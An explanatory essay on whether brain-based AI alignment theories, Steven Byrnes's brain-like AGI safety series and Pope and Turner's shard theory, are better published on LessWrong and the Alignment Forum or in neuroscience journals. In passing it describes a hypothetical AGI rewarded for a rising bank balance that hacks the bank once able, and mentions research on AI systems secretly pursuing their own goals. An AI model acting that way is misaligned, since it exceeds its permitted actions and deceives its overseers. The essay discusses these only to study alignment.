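# Publishing brain-based theories of AI alignment on forums or in journals

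## The theories and the two ways of publishing them

Brain-based alignment theories are about how to give AI systems good values, and they rest on claims about how the brain learns and rewards itself. They belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Two are much better known than the rest. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies how to make "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI that can figure things out and get things done across the whole range of human activity. Shard theory, developed mainly by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes human values as many context-dependent influences on decisions, built up by past rewards.

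All three men published this work on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot for alignment research. They did not take it to journals, although many of their claims are about neuroscience, which has its own journals. Whether they chose well depends partly on what the theories claim and partly on what each kind of outlet does with a text.

### Why alignment researchers study the brain's reward system

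In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Many neuroscientists think the brain learns in a similar way, in which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) goes further and traces every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, directly or indirectly to an innate reward function.

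If programmers build an AGI on the same principles, its code will also include a reward function, and they can choose any function they like. Byrnes argues that the wrong choice would produce a system indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows the right one. The human brain is the obvious place to look for clues, because its reward function, together with upbringing, usually produces people who care about at least some others.

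The argument applies to one possible kind of AI, which Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022), the opening post of the series, he defines it as algorithms that share the key ingredients of human intelligence, whether researchers copied them from the brain or reinvented them. He does not mean a neuron-by-neuron simulation, and he expects builders to leave out whatever they can. He notes that some people born without a cerebellum live independently and have jobs. He considers it well over 50% likely that AGI will be brain-like enough for his work to be very relevant, but he sees hardly any overlap with the safety of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Adam Marblestone, who has worked on the links between neuroscience and AI, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if language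 models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

Pope and Turner connect brains and present-day AI more closely. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced shard theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Humans are the only general intelligences known to have acquired human-compatible values, so Pope and Turner start by asking how humans acquired them. If the two kinds of learning are similar enough, the answer should also apply to the kind of neural networks companies already train.

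### Byrnes's theory

Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch. By this he means that a region starts without useful content, so its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and then acquires content through a learning algorithm. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022) he puts three large structures in this category: the cortex (in which he includes the hippocampus, a memory region), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. He calls the three together the learning subsystem. In 2022 he estimated that it takes up 96% of the brain, and in 2024 he changed this to a more cautious "more than 90%".

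This claim is narrower than the old idea that the mind is a blank slate. Genes may still fix the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. For machine-learning readers, Byrnes draws a comparison with a new neural network, which may have an intricate design but starts with random connection strengths. For neuroscientists, he uses the example of memory: the ability to recall things is very useful, but a newborn has almost nothing to recall.

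Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence. Some developmental researchers attribute newborns' movements to the brainstem rather than the cortex, although Byrnes admits that he does not know which experiments on newborns to trust. The cortex also has a broadly similar structure throughout, even though it handles tasks as different as vision and language, which makes sense if similar learning algorithms run everywhere on different inputs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and Byrnes finds it hard to see how a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each of their connections. If the fine wiring is random, the cells downstream must learn to use the signals they receive.

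Most of his confidence, however, comes from having spent years explaining facts of neuroscience and psychology under this assumption without hitting the dead ends he would expect if it were false. That may be a good reason for him, but a reader cannot easily check it without reading a large body of his writing.

Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the steering subsystem. *Two subsystems* (2022) describes it as containing circuits that genes specify in some detail, such as those for vomiting, hunger, and goosebumps in the cold. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The steering subsystem has its own sensory processing for such purposes, separate from that of the cortex.

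The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem training signals, most importantly reward. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why the human and squirrel cortex, which may run much the same algorithms, end up with such different skills. In his deliberately simple version, a squirrel's brainstem gives reward for burying nuts in autumn, and a human's gives reward for reaching high social status.

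Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague will probably feel ashamed, and on this theory the unpleasantness of shame must come from the steering subsystem. But "colleague" and "mistake" are learned concepts. Genes cannot connect an innate circuit to the neurons for "colleague", because which neurons will carry that concept depends on what the person later learns. Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive science term for the question of how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for.

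His solution is a set of circuits that he calls thought assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he places mainly in the striatum. They work as follows:

- Each thought assessor learns to predict one particular signal of the steering subsystem, for example the signal that goes with a sweet taste or with crying. Its inputs come from whatever the cortex is currently representing.
- The real signal then arrives, and the error in the prediction adjusts the assessor's connections. Inputs that improved the prediction stay, and the others weaken. After enough practice, merely thinking "I'm going to eat candy" produces a prediction of sweetness.
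- The predictions together make up a scorecard whose format is the same in everyone. Innate circuits can respond to the scorecard even though the thought behind it means nothing to them.
- The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with information about hunger, pain and so on, and returns an overall value for the thought. A thought with a high value persists and can lead to action. One with a low value gives way to another.

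In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes uses goslings as a simple illustration. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a boot. Byrnes supposes that a crude innate detector of mother-like objects trains one thought assessor during those hours, and that the training then stops permanently. The assessor then responds to that particular goose or boot, and the steering subsystem can give reward for staying near it. Byrnes presents this as practice in using the model and does not claim that the biology is correct.

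Shame requires a more complex mechanism, because no innate detector can pick out what another person thinks of you. Byrnes relies on what he calls transient empathetic simulation. Suppose a thought assessor has learned to predict a wince whenever the cortex represents "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" involves some of the same neurons, so it sets off a weaker version of the same prediction. Thinking about another person's feeling can therefore send the steering subsystem a faint copy of it.

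Marblestone explains the theory with the case of the colleague, which would then go roughly as follows. The speaker notices the mistake and imagines the colleague's disappointment. Assessors that learned from the speaker's own disappointments respond faintly, and another assessor indicates that the speaker thinks highly of the colleague. An innate circuit that receives both signals issues negative reward, and the speaker feels shame, although nothing in the steering subsystem represents a colleague or a mistake.

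No one has found such a circuit in people. Researchers have identified groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus that drive social behaviour, including one that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard linked to loneliness. These findings make the general approach more plausible but do not test the particular mechanism. Marblestone, who commented on drafts of the series and admires the theory, says its details are far from validated.

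Byrnes expects AGI developers to include the few drives that a system needs to become intelligent, such as curiosity, and to add whatever goal suits them, such as a rising bank balance. He does not expect them to include social instincts, because a system can be intelligent without the usual ones. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who reason and plan well. A system rewarded for a rising bank balance would do its job while it was weak, but would become dangerous once it could hack the bank. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how human social instincts operate before anyone builds such a system, so that developers have something better to put in the reward function.

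### Shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, bring together a sequence of posts on how people come to have values and what this implies for AI. Charles Foster and Logan Smith are the other two authors. The central post, *The shard theory of human values*, makes three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts with more or less random local connections, even if genes determine its overall layout.
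- The brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects itself when it is wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning.
- The brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits detect simple events, such as sugar on the tongue, and the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to them.

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby who drinks from a juice pouch by chance. The sugar triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever it had just been doing, such as reaching out at the sight of a pouch. With repetition, the reaching becomes a habit. Meanwhile, the baby's brain builds a model of the world by making predictions, and that model comes to include juice pouches as objects that exist even when nobody is looking at them. Reward then also strengthens thoughts that involve this concept, so an older child will look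 for juice in another room or favour a plan because it ends with juice.

An influence of this kind is called a shard. A person has many shards, each active only in some situations. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for and against plans. The juice shard bids for plans that the child's world model connects with drinking juice, and a shard for staying near a parent may bid against one of those plans. The child's behaviour depends on how these influences combine.

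The theory extends the same process to what people ordinarily call values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, where Turner was working, uses friendship as its example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a lasting inclination towards friendship. On this view, evolution produced some fairly crude reward circuits and a learning algorithm, but the genome doesn't specify human values in any detail.

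It also follows that people mostly want the things reward has taught them to want, such as juice or company, and not reward itself. This makes Pope and Turner more hopeful about AI than Byrnes is. Developers decide what to reinforce during training. If values form as shard theory describes, developers might be able to cultivate cooperative values without first defining cooperation in code.

Shard theory's assumption that the cortex learns from scratch comes from Byrnes. Pope and Turner adopted his strong version, in which the striatum and the cerebellum learn from scratch too. Their central post links to his post on the subject, as does an earlier post in the sequence, Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. In that earlier post, Turner argues that genes cannot simply attach fear to the concept of death, because the concept will not form at a predictable place in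 the brain. Byrnes poses the same problem about innate circuits and learned concepts.

Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner about how much is innate. Byrnes looks for specific evolved circuits behind specific social feelings, while Pope and Turner expect the explanation to be mostly simple rewards and a great deal of learning. Both theories depend on large parts of the brain starting without content, so a neuroscientist who could show that they do not would damage both.

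Byrnes posted an earlier version of his framework in September 2020, but the main texts appeared between January and September 2022. His 15-part series, about as long as a 300-page book, ran from January to 17 May, and he has revised it since. Turner's post on the genome followed on 7 July and the central shard theory post on 4 September.

### The authors' backgrounds

None of the three trained as a neuroscientist. Byrnes has a PhD in physics, and the neuroscience podcast episode *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (Brain Inspired, 2022) presented him as a physicist who had moved into AGI safety. He wrote the series with private funding. Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University when the shard theory posts came out. Turner had completed a doctorate on AI alignment there before he went to Berkeley.

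A neuroscientist who came across these theories would therefore not have known the authors from laboratories, conferences or earlier papers in the field. This does not make the theories worse, but it left the reader little to judge them by except the texts, which are long and which no editor had asked another neuroscientist to check.

### How the forums work

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong. Moderators look at a newcomer's first contributions, but established authors publish when they think the text is ready. Many authors ask for criticism beforehand. Byrnes, for example, thanks eleven people, including Marblestone, for critical comments on his drafts. Their criticism can be as demanding as peer review, but the author chooses the critics and decides what to do about their comments.

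After publication, readers vote the post up or down. Votes from users with high standing count for more, and the site displays high-scoring posts more prominently. The score shows how much voters liked or valued a post, but not whether they were competent to judge its neuroscience, and most readers of an alignment site presumably are not.

Detailed criticism happens in the comments, which are open to all and often pseudonymous. Under Byrnes's post on learning from scratch, for instance, one commenter cited recordings from animals that had never seen anything to dispute that the wiring of the cortex starts out random. Byrnes replied, the commenter raised further points, and later readers can still see the whole exchange. Authors can change their posts at any time. Byrnes keeps a dated list of changes at the bottom of each of his posts, though the site does not require it.

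The Alignment Forum uses the same software as LessWrong, but only members can post or comment there directly. Administrators give membership to people with a record of alignment research, so it is a sign that someone knows that field, but not that they know about the brain. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can respond. The two sites keep separate scores, and the central shard theory post has 261 points on LessWrong and 74 on the Alignment Forum.

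### How journals work

When an author submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor decides whether to publish it. The editor reads it and can reject it straight away, for example because it is too long or falls outside the journal's subject. Otherwise the editor invites specialists, usually two or three, to assess it. They send reports to the editor, who passes them on to the author, typically without the reviewers' names.

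The editor then accepts the manuscript, rejects it, or asks for changes, which is the most common decision when the reports are reasonably favourable. The author revises the text and answers the reviewers point by point, and the reviewers may read the revised version. The process commonly takes several months and can take more than a year, during which the author normally may not submit the manuscript to another journal. Some journals publish the reports alongside the finished article, but most keep both the reports and the rejected manuscripts private.

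In machine learning, conferences do much of what journals do in other subjects. They peer-review papers on a fixed timetable. Authors submit by a deadline, reviewers score the papers, authors get a short period to reply, and the organisers announce decisions a few months after the deadline. Several large conferences make the reviews public.

Authors in many fields also post preprints, which are papers put on a public academic server without peer review. The people who run the server may check that a preprint is scholarly and on topic, but they do not judge whether it is correct, so its correctness has had no more scrutiny than a forum post's. Researchers can find and cite a preprint more easily than a forum post because it has the format of an academic paper and a permanent address, and academic search engines list it. Most journals accept manuscripts already posted as preprints, and an author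 can also post the same ideas on a forum. Byrnes's series, for example, is now available as a PDF on a preprint server alongside the original posts.

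## The case for publishing on the forums

When the founders of the Alignment Forum introduced it in 2018, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. They chose a website because they expected it to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". In their view, specialists still review a forum post, but in public and after publication.

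Byrnes has made the most detailed case for the forums from an author's point of view. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, posted on LessWrong that alignment researchers outside universities should write up their work for machine-learning venues. Byrnes replied in the comments that his decision not to was "not even a close call". He had worked on alignment full-time for two years, had written no peer-reviewed papers about it and had no immediate plans to.

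### Research time and signs of progress

Byrnes first argued that writing a paper and getting it into a machine-learning conference takes time that the author could spend on research. He accepted that this might be worthwhile for the people and projects Krueger had in mind, but he doubted that almost everyone in the community was publishing too little and that funders should push them to publish more.

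He then distinguished actual progress from "legible signs of progress", such as a list of publications, which a funder or an employer can easily recognise. Grants, jobs and status depend on these signs, so researchers have an incentive to put too much effort into them and too little into the progress itself. Byrnes pointed to academics' own complaints that researchers exaggerate how original their results are, follow fashions, and split one result into several papers.

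Some research funders make the same complaint. In *Scientific Publishing* (2025), Seemay Chou, a co-founder of the private science funder Astera Institute, writes that journals favour tidy stories, so authors rearrange the order of events and leave out results that do not fit. She reports that when Arcadia Science, a research company, stopped publishing in journals, its scientists became more creative and began to release failed attempts and abandoned ideas. Chou helps oversee both organisations and gives no measurements, so this is weak evidence that leaving journals improves research. But she does describe a pressure that a theory like Byrnes's would face, because a book-length account of the whole brain is hard to cut into articles.

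Byrnes next divided a researcher's work into figuring things out, telling the alignment community, and telling machine-learning researchers. He thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut the first two by half or more. The loss would be much greater if the need to publish also changed what they chose to work on. He leaned towards thinking that the community already spent slightly too much effort on the machine-learning audience, though he added that it should spend some.

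He compared alignment with climate science, where he wants modellers to spend most of their time improving their models together, in their own jargon, while other people write the popular books. He expected alignment researchers in computer science departments to keep explaining the field's ideas to their colleagues, and gave Krueger and CHAI, the Berkeley centre, as examples.

This part of the argument fits the brain-based theories badly. Shard theory's main authors were a doctoral student in computer science and a researcher at CHAI, the people Byrnes was relying on, and they too published the theory on the forums. Byrnes's own work needed neuroscientists more than machine-learning researchers, and he did not name anyone in a neuroscience department who was passing alignment ideas on. His estimate that research output could fall by half is a guess, and it concerns machine-learning conference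 papers. He said he had nothing to offer such a conference, "as opposed to neuroscience".

Finally, Byrnes argued that even if outsiders hear too little about alignment, peer-reviewed papers may not be the solution. Anyone who can write a machine-learning paper can also write a post without alignment jargon. He thought such a post would be about as likely to reach machine-learning researchers, since many conference papers find few readers, and would take "absurdly less time". Many machine-learning researchers already write blog posts to accompany their papers because the posts are easier to read. If readers want something formal to cite, an author can post a preprint, which Byrnes considered a great choice in some cases.

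### Reaching neuroscientists without papers

Byrnes also described how he tries to reach neuroscientists:

- He writes some of his posts for them. These posts start from what a neuroscientist is likely to believe and do not assume knowledge from other fields.
- When a post discusses a particular neuroscientist's work, he sometimes emails that person and asks for comments before he publishes.
- When he has questions about a paper, he sometimes emails its author to start a conversation.
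- He looks for reasons to contact the handful of neuroscientists whose work he considers unusually relevant to AGI, and he reported some success.

He felt "pretty confident" that this, together with word of mouth, had made far more neuroscientists familiar with his detailed ideas than journal papers would have for the same effort. He gave no count of the neuroscientists to support this estimate, and nobody can know how many people would have read the papers he didn't write.

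He did offer one observation in support. Sometimes he reads a peer-reviewed paper closely and contacts the author, who says Byrnes may be the first person to have read it in detail, apart from close collaborators and the referees. If that is common, a journal article by an unknown physicist could easily have gone unread. But the referees did read those papers in detail, and a forum post has none. Byrnes might have gained more from two or three specialists obliged to work through his argument than from a larger number who had only heard of it.

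Another limit of email is that it reaches only the people the author thinks of contacting. A neuroscientist who could have spotted a mistake, but whom Byrnes didn't know, would have been more likely to come across a journal article. Another participant in the discussion, who publishes both on forums and in peer-reviewed outlets, described Byrnes as unusually proactive. This participant thought that researchers without peer-reviewed work would in many ways find it harder to engage with academics than to publish such work, especially if, unlike Byrnes, they have no PhD.

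### Public comments and private reports

A commenter in the same discussion, who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, thought that other fields should copy the Alignment Forum. He argued that public discussion of a post gives readers far more analysis in the same time, and he called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". He considered rigour a separate issue, because a site could use tags to distinguish long, careful work from quick notes. He said that someone had proposed this kind of publishing for neuroscience in about 2003, partly to give reviewers credit for their work, but that neuroscientists were too attached to their habits to change.

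Some neuroscientists who remain in the field are also dissatisfied with journals. Dan Goodman, a computational neuroscientist, announced in *Ending support for legacy academic publishing* that he would stop volunteering for the current system and spend the time building alternatives. He argues that journals began as a way to distribute research, which the internet now does, and that peer review is a fairly recent addition. *Nature* began using it systematically only in 1973, and *The Lancet* in 1976. His argument is a reason to leave journals, but a neuroscientist who accepted it would still want other neuroscientists among the reviewers, which isn't guaranteed on LessWrong.

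The former neuroscientist also wrote that people on LessWrong took criticism much more gracefully than those in his old field, computational cognitive neuroscience. Commenting on a post that criticised a prominent approach to alignment, he noted with approval that one of the approach's main proponents had begun his reply with "thank you". He attributed the difference to LessWrong's culture, in which people are supposed to be proud of changing their minds. He thought this made them somewhat resistant to motivated reasoning, but not immune.

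He had nevertheless been keeping his own criticisms to himself. He felt he lacked the standing to be taken seriously, and he worried that his objections would irritate people and make them less willing to think about the questions. Other users replied that the site often responds well to criticism from little-known people, and he decided to speak up more, politely. His comparison is one person's impression of two communities, but he had worked in both.

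In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) thanks a coworker for finding a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts about social drives, which led him to rethink and rewrite them completely. He also thanks a reader whose patient, sceptical questions in comment threads led directly to two further posts. However, the coworker found the mistake before the public could comment, and an author preparing a journal article can also ask a colleague to read a draft.

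Chou cites the reported discovery of a room-temperature superconductor in 2023 as a success for public criticism. The researchers released their study outside the journals, critics attacked it on Twitter, and within a month several independent teams had produced results against it, much faster than any journal could have managed. However, the claim was sensational, and other laboratories could test it quickly. A theory about how the brain produces compassion attracts less attention, and critics have to read a great deal before they can begin to evaluate it.

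### How long publication takes

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. He says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest machine learning conferences take about three months.

A theoretical paper about the brain would more naturally go to a neuroscience journal. *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* is a plausible choice because it publishes theoretical articles and no empirical papers, according to PubsHub, a directory of journals. Manusights' author guide, *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews Submission Process*, reports 124 days from submission to acceptance and three more until the article is online. *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* promotes theoretical modelling of the brain, and LetPub, another site for authors, puts its average peer review at 6 to 12 weeks. At the much more prestigious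 *Nature Neuroscience*, acceptance takes 399 days, according to Manusights' *Nature Neuroscience Review Time*.

The life-sciences journal *eLife*, which carries a good deal of neuroscience, instead publishes the manuscripts its editors choose for review along with the reviewers' comments. The author then decides what to revise. Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for *eLife*, report a median of 96 days from submission to this first reviewed version in 2025.

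| Outlet | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | From the author's decision to publish until the post is online | Immediate, with comments often following within hours |
| *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* | Peer review only | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Fastest machine-learning conferences | Whole process | About 3 months |
| *eLife* | Submission to first reviewed version | 96 days |
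| *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* | Submission to online publication | 127 days |
| *Nature Neuroscience* | Submission to acceptance | 399 days |

These figures exclude the time an author loses by resubmitting a rejected manuscript to another journal. Chou estimates that this cycle generally takes 6 to 12 months or more. Rodgers and Pattinson report that about 80% of preprints on the two main servers for biology and medicine later appear in journals, on average 250 days after the preprint.

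But an editor who isn't interested usually decides quickly. The first decision takes about five days at *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* and nine at *Nature Neuroscience*, and *eLife* takes a median of eight days to turn down a manuscript without review. Byrnes could have learned within a couple of weeks whether a given journal would consider his theory. The larger burden would have been writing a manuscript that an editor might want.

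How much a delay matters also depends on the subject. Hobbhahn says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, but he is talking about research on the newest models, which companies soon replace. Byrnes's theory is about the brain and a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, so it would not have gone out of date during four months of review.

Speed was more useful for the exchange between the theorists. Pope and Turner published their central post, which builds on Byrnes's claim about learning from scratch, less than four months after he finished his series. Waiting for a journal article by Byrnes would probably have taken longer, though a preprint would have let them move just as fast.

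The forums also let an author publish often. Byrnes put four posts on LessWrong between 2 and 17 February 2026, and each drew between 11 and 28 comments. A month earlier he had announced a revised version of his whole series, which drew one comment. Most of the series was several years old by then, which may explain the low response, but readers had little there to help them judge whether the revisions were sound. *An alignment journal* (2026), written by the founders of a planned journal for alignment research, describes the same problem. It grants that online distribution is extremely rapid and that a few papers receive deep scrutiny, but says that all except the most popular work often gets no thorough expert review.

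### Free access and revision

Forum posts are free to publish and free to read, while journals usually charge either the author or the reader. LetPub lists a fee of $3,295 to publish an article in *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience*, where articles are free to read. Universities and research grants often cover such fees, but an independent researcher may have neither. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, 2025) criticises commercial publishers for making large profits from reviewers' unpaid work while charging substantial fees for open access.

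For readers, this advantage is smaller than it looks. An author who publishes in a subscription journal can usually leave a free preprint online.

Authors can revise forum posts more freely than journal articles. Byrnes could lower his estimate of how much of the brain learns from scratch as soon as he thought it necessary. In 2025 he made what he calls an important correction to a 2024 post and an important addition to one from 2022. In January 2026 he went through the entire series again and listed the main changes in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*. A journal author has to ask the editor to publish a correction, and Chou says that journals rarely correct mistakes. Even at eLife, where authors decide what to revise, they eventually declare one version final.

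Revising a post can make earlier criticism look mistaken. Someone who disputed Byrnes's original estimate in 2022 would now appear to be attacking a claim that Byrnes does not make, unless the reader checked his list of changes.

### Whether forum authors have a reason to write for outsiders

One objection is that an author whose funders and colleagues all read the forums has little reason to write for anyone else. Byrnes raised it himself in the 2023 discussion, guessing that one of his critics had it in mind. He agreed that someone should communicate with outsiders, but said that academics who worry about AI risk were already doing so and would continue.

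Krueger's post suggested instead making funding depend on publications or other results that outsiders can assess. One commenter replied that thousands of researchers already work under that condition and asked what a dozen more would change. Another answered that funders do not pay those thousands to produce the right kinds of work. The exchange left open whether alignment researchers would still do that work if they had to satisfy reviewers as well.

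Astera has funded Byrnes since August 2022, and in June 2025 Chou announced that the work it funds should not go to traditional journals. This makes switching to journals harder for Byrnes now. It cannot explain why he chose the forums, because he finished the original series before the funding began and defended his choice two years before the announcement.

The policy is not meant to keep research within one community, though. Chou wanted published work to have a permanent identifier and to be easy to find with ordinary academic search tools, and a forum post on its own does poorly on both counts. When outside collaborators want a journal article, Astera says its researchers can publish their part openly first, and the collaborators can then reuse and cite it in the manuscript they submit. Byrnes could therefore still contribute to a journal article if he found neuroscientists who wanted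 to write one.

Byrnes's emails to neuroscientists are a better answer to the objection than his argument about academics, because no journal or university required him to send them. But an author with less initiative could do well on the forums without ever contacting a neuroscientist.

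## The case for publishing in journals

Krueger's 2023 post is a short, admittedly stylised account of a few conversations with alignment researchers outside universities. Krueger, who has led a research group on deep learning and alignment at the University of Cambridge, had told these researchers to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They gave him three reasons for not doing so:

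- They could simply talk to each other, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger replied that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as AI improved.
- They did not know how to write machine-learning papers. Krueger told them to learn, or to hire someone who could help.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger saw this as a problem of incentives, which is why he suggested tying funding to work that outsiders can assess.

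The first two reasons do not explain why the brain-based theories stayed on the forums. Byrnes wanted to talk to neuroscientists, and few of them worked with him. Pope and Turner had trained in computer science, where doctoral students learn to write papers. Only the third resembles a reason Byrnes has given. But Krueger's point about strangers applies to Byrnes too, because his emails reached only neuroscientists he already knew of.

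In the comments, Krueger explained why academics overlook so much alignment research. He said much of it is never made public, and the rest is often released as documents of about 100 pages. He thought academics had good reasons to ignore work that falls short of their standards of rigour and presentation. Byrnes's series is public and carefully organised, but it is three times as long as the documents Krueger complained about.

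### Whether avoiding journals protects authors

Krueger also suggested, "cynically" in his word, that not publishing creates a moat around an author's research. Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to go through the author, and more skilled and experienced researchers don't come along to demolish the work or do it better. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, but that people might not notice this incentive in themselves.

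Others in the discussion disagreed. One commenter pointed out that anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free, whereas many journals charge for access. Another reply was that authors who stay out of journals are less protected, because other people can take their ideas.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, believed the authors' own explanation that they don't think academic publishing is worth the time. He wrote that they are either right about how much time it takes or exaggerate it because academic writing is boring and frustrating. He found both possibilities much more plausible than Krueger's explanation, but agreed with Krueger that more of the authors should publish. Krueger answered that avoiding journals shields authors from competition whatever they intend.

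Krueger's suspicion about gatekeeping does not fit the brain-based theories. The main texts are free to read, and Byrnes sought criticism of his from neuroscientists. The point about competition is more plausible, because a physicist who writes about the hypothalamus on an alignment site will rarely get comments from a specialist on it, while a journal editor would try to find one.

### Costs to the author and benefits to others

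Byrnes had argued that whether a paper is worth the time depends on the person and the project. David Manheim replied that this was the wrong calculation, in comments the Alignment Forum collects under *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*. He described publication as a public good, because the author does the work but most of the benefit goes to other people. Authors who consider only themselves will therefore publish too little.

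Byrnes could accept this argument and still not publish in a journal, because the research he would have to give up also benefits the field, and a free forum post is also a public good. The argument therefore depends on how many people would read, trust or build on a journal article but not a post. Manheim thought the effort was often worthwhile, particularly to reach readers outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supports much of alignment research.

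His second argument was about the quality of the work. Researchers can easily tell themselves that they are making progress, he wrote, when reviewers would quickly show that someone had already done the work or that the author had not thought it through. Transformer reports a similar complaint from academics who study how computers process language. They say newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models do not engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

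The brain-based theories run the same risk, because psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about how much of the mind is innate. A reviewer would probably have asked Byrnes, Pope and Turner to explain in detail how their claims differ from earlier positions in that debate.

Outside reviewers are also less likely to want a theory to be true. Transformer describes a 2025 paper on research into scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a close-knit group who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into their results, as ape language researchers did 50 years ago. Byrnes is confident in learning from scratch mostly because of his own experience using the idea, so he had good reason to seek the opinion of someone without that experience.

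Manheim also worried that people who have never written a peer-reviewed paper do not learn how, and so cannot move to academic outlets later. He admitted that he might be underestimating how much effort the learning takes. Issa Rice, who worked with him on turning a forum post into a paper for a preprint server, guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking. Rice then logged 89 hours on the conversion, and Manheim estimated that his own work had added another 20 to 60. Much of the time went into further writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements, unlike changing the style and struggling with the page layout.

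Converting all 15 posts in Byrnes's series into journal articles, at about 150 hours each, would have taken more than a year of full-time work, not counting peer review. A single article on his central claim might have taken a month. These estimates support Byrnes if he had to convert all the posts or none, but writing one article seems feasible.

Byrnes had clearly made such a calculation, but Manheim suspected that many researchers never had. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped to found the field, had good reasons to stay out of academia, but that others followed without asking whether those reasons applied to them.

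### Narrower claims in a fixed text

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher who used to work at CHAI, criticised LessWrong in a long argument on Twitter. He thought the site had too many grand theories and too little of the boring follow-up work needed to investigate them. He said that academic publishing, despite its many faults, produces incremental work that meets a minimum standard and relates its results to earlier research.

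Byrnes counted splitting results across papers among those faults, but some splitting might have helped a theory of the whole brain. Specialists on the cerebellum could have checked an article solely about whether it learns from scratch, without needing an opinion on compassion or AGI.

A journal article also stays the same after publication, which makes it easier to settle what an author claimed. Hadfield-Menell said that for ten years people from LessWrong had argued with him about a claim he never made. He had co-written a paper on a mathematical framework in which a machine is uncertain about what a person wants. He meant the framework as a way to analyse alignment problems, but his critics attacked it as a proposed solution. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the critics were responding to bolder public statements by Stuart Russell, a co-author, and that Hadfield-Menell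 had never corrected them on the site.

The paper did not prevent the misunderstanding, but Hadfield-Menell could at least point to its exact wording. Critics of Byrnes have to keep track of a series he has revised repeatedly. But peer reviewers can misread a paper too. Lawrence Chan, who also worked at CHAI, recalled that reviewers harshly criticised a related paper because they mistook the framework for a proposed algorithm.

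### What a busy reader can infer

A neuroscientist who comes across Byrnes's book-length series has to decide whether to read it before knowing whether it is good. Most neuroscientists will judge it by what they can see in a minute, such as the author's field and where the series appeared.

When a neuroscience journal accepts a paper, readers can infer that an editor thought it mattered to neuroscientists and that the author answered specialists' objections well enough to satisfy the editor. The theory may still be wrong, but readers have some reason to expect that it contains no elementary mistakes.

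When a paper is posted on LessWrong, readers can conclude only that its author thought it was ready. The Alignment Forum is selective, and its moderators do not consider even a job in alignment sufficient for membership, but few neuroscientists will know that. Hadfield-Menell, who knows the community well, said he had no idea what standard a LessWrong post had to meet. He said everyone at least knows that peer review exists and means something.

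An example with invented numbers shows how much a journal's selection could help readers. Suppose 1,000 people outside neuroscience write ambitious theories of the brain, and 50 of the theories deserve a careful reading. All 1,000 people submit to a journal, which accepts 20 of the 50 good theories and 38 of the other 950. About one in three of the accepted theories is good, compared with one in twenty on a site where all 1,000 are posted.

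Only 30 of the 942 theories that the journal rejected are good (about 3%). A neuroscientist who assumes that Byrnes tried the journals and failed will count Byrnes's theory among the rejects, although he chose not to submit it. A commenter on Krueger's post saw this happen after showing LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had reasons for rejecting the work. Others couldn't judge the work because it had too little mathematics or code.

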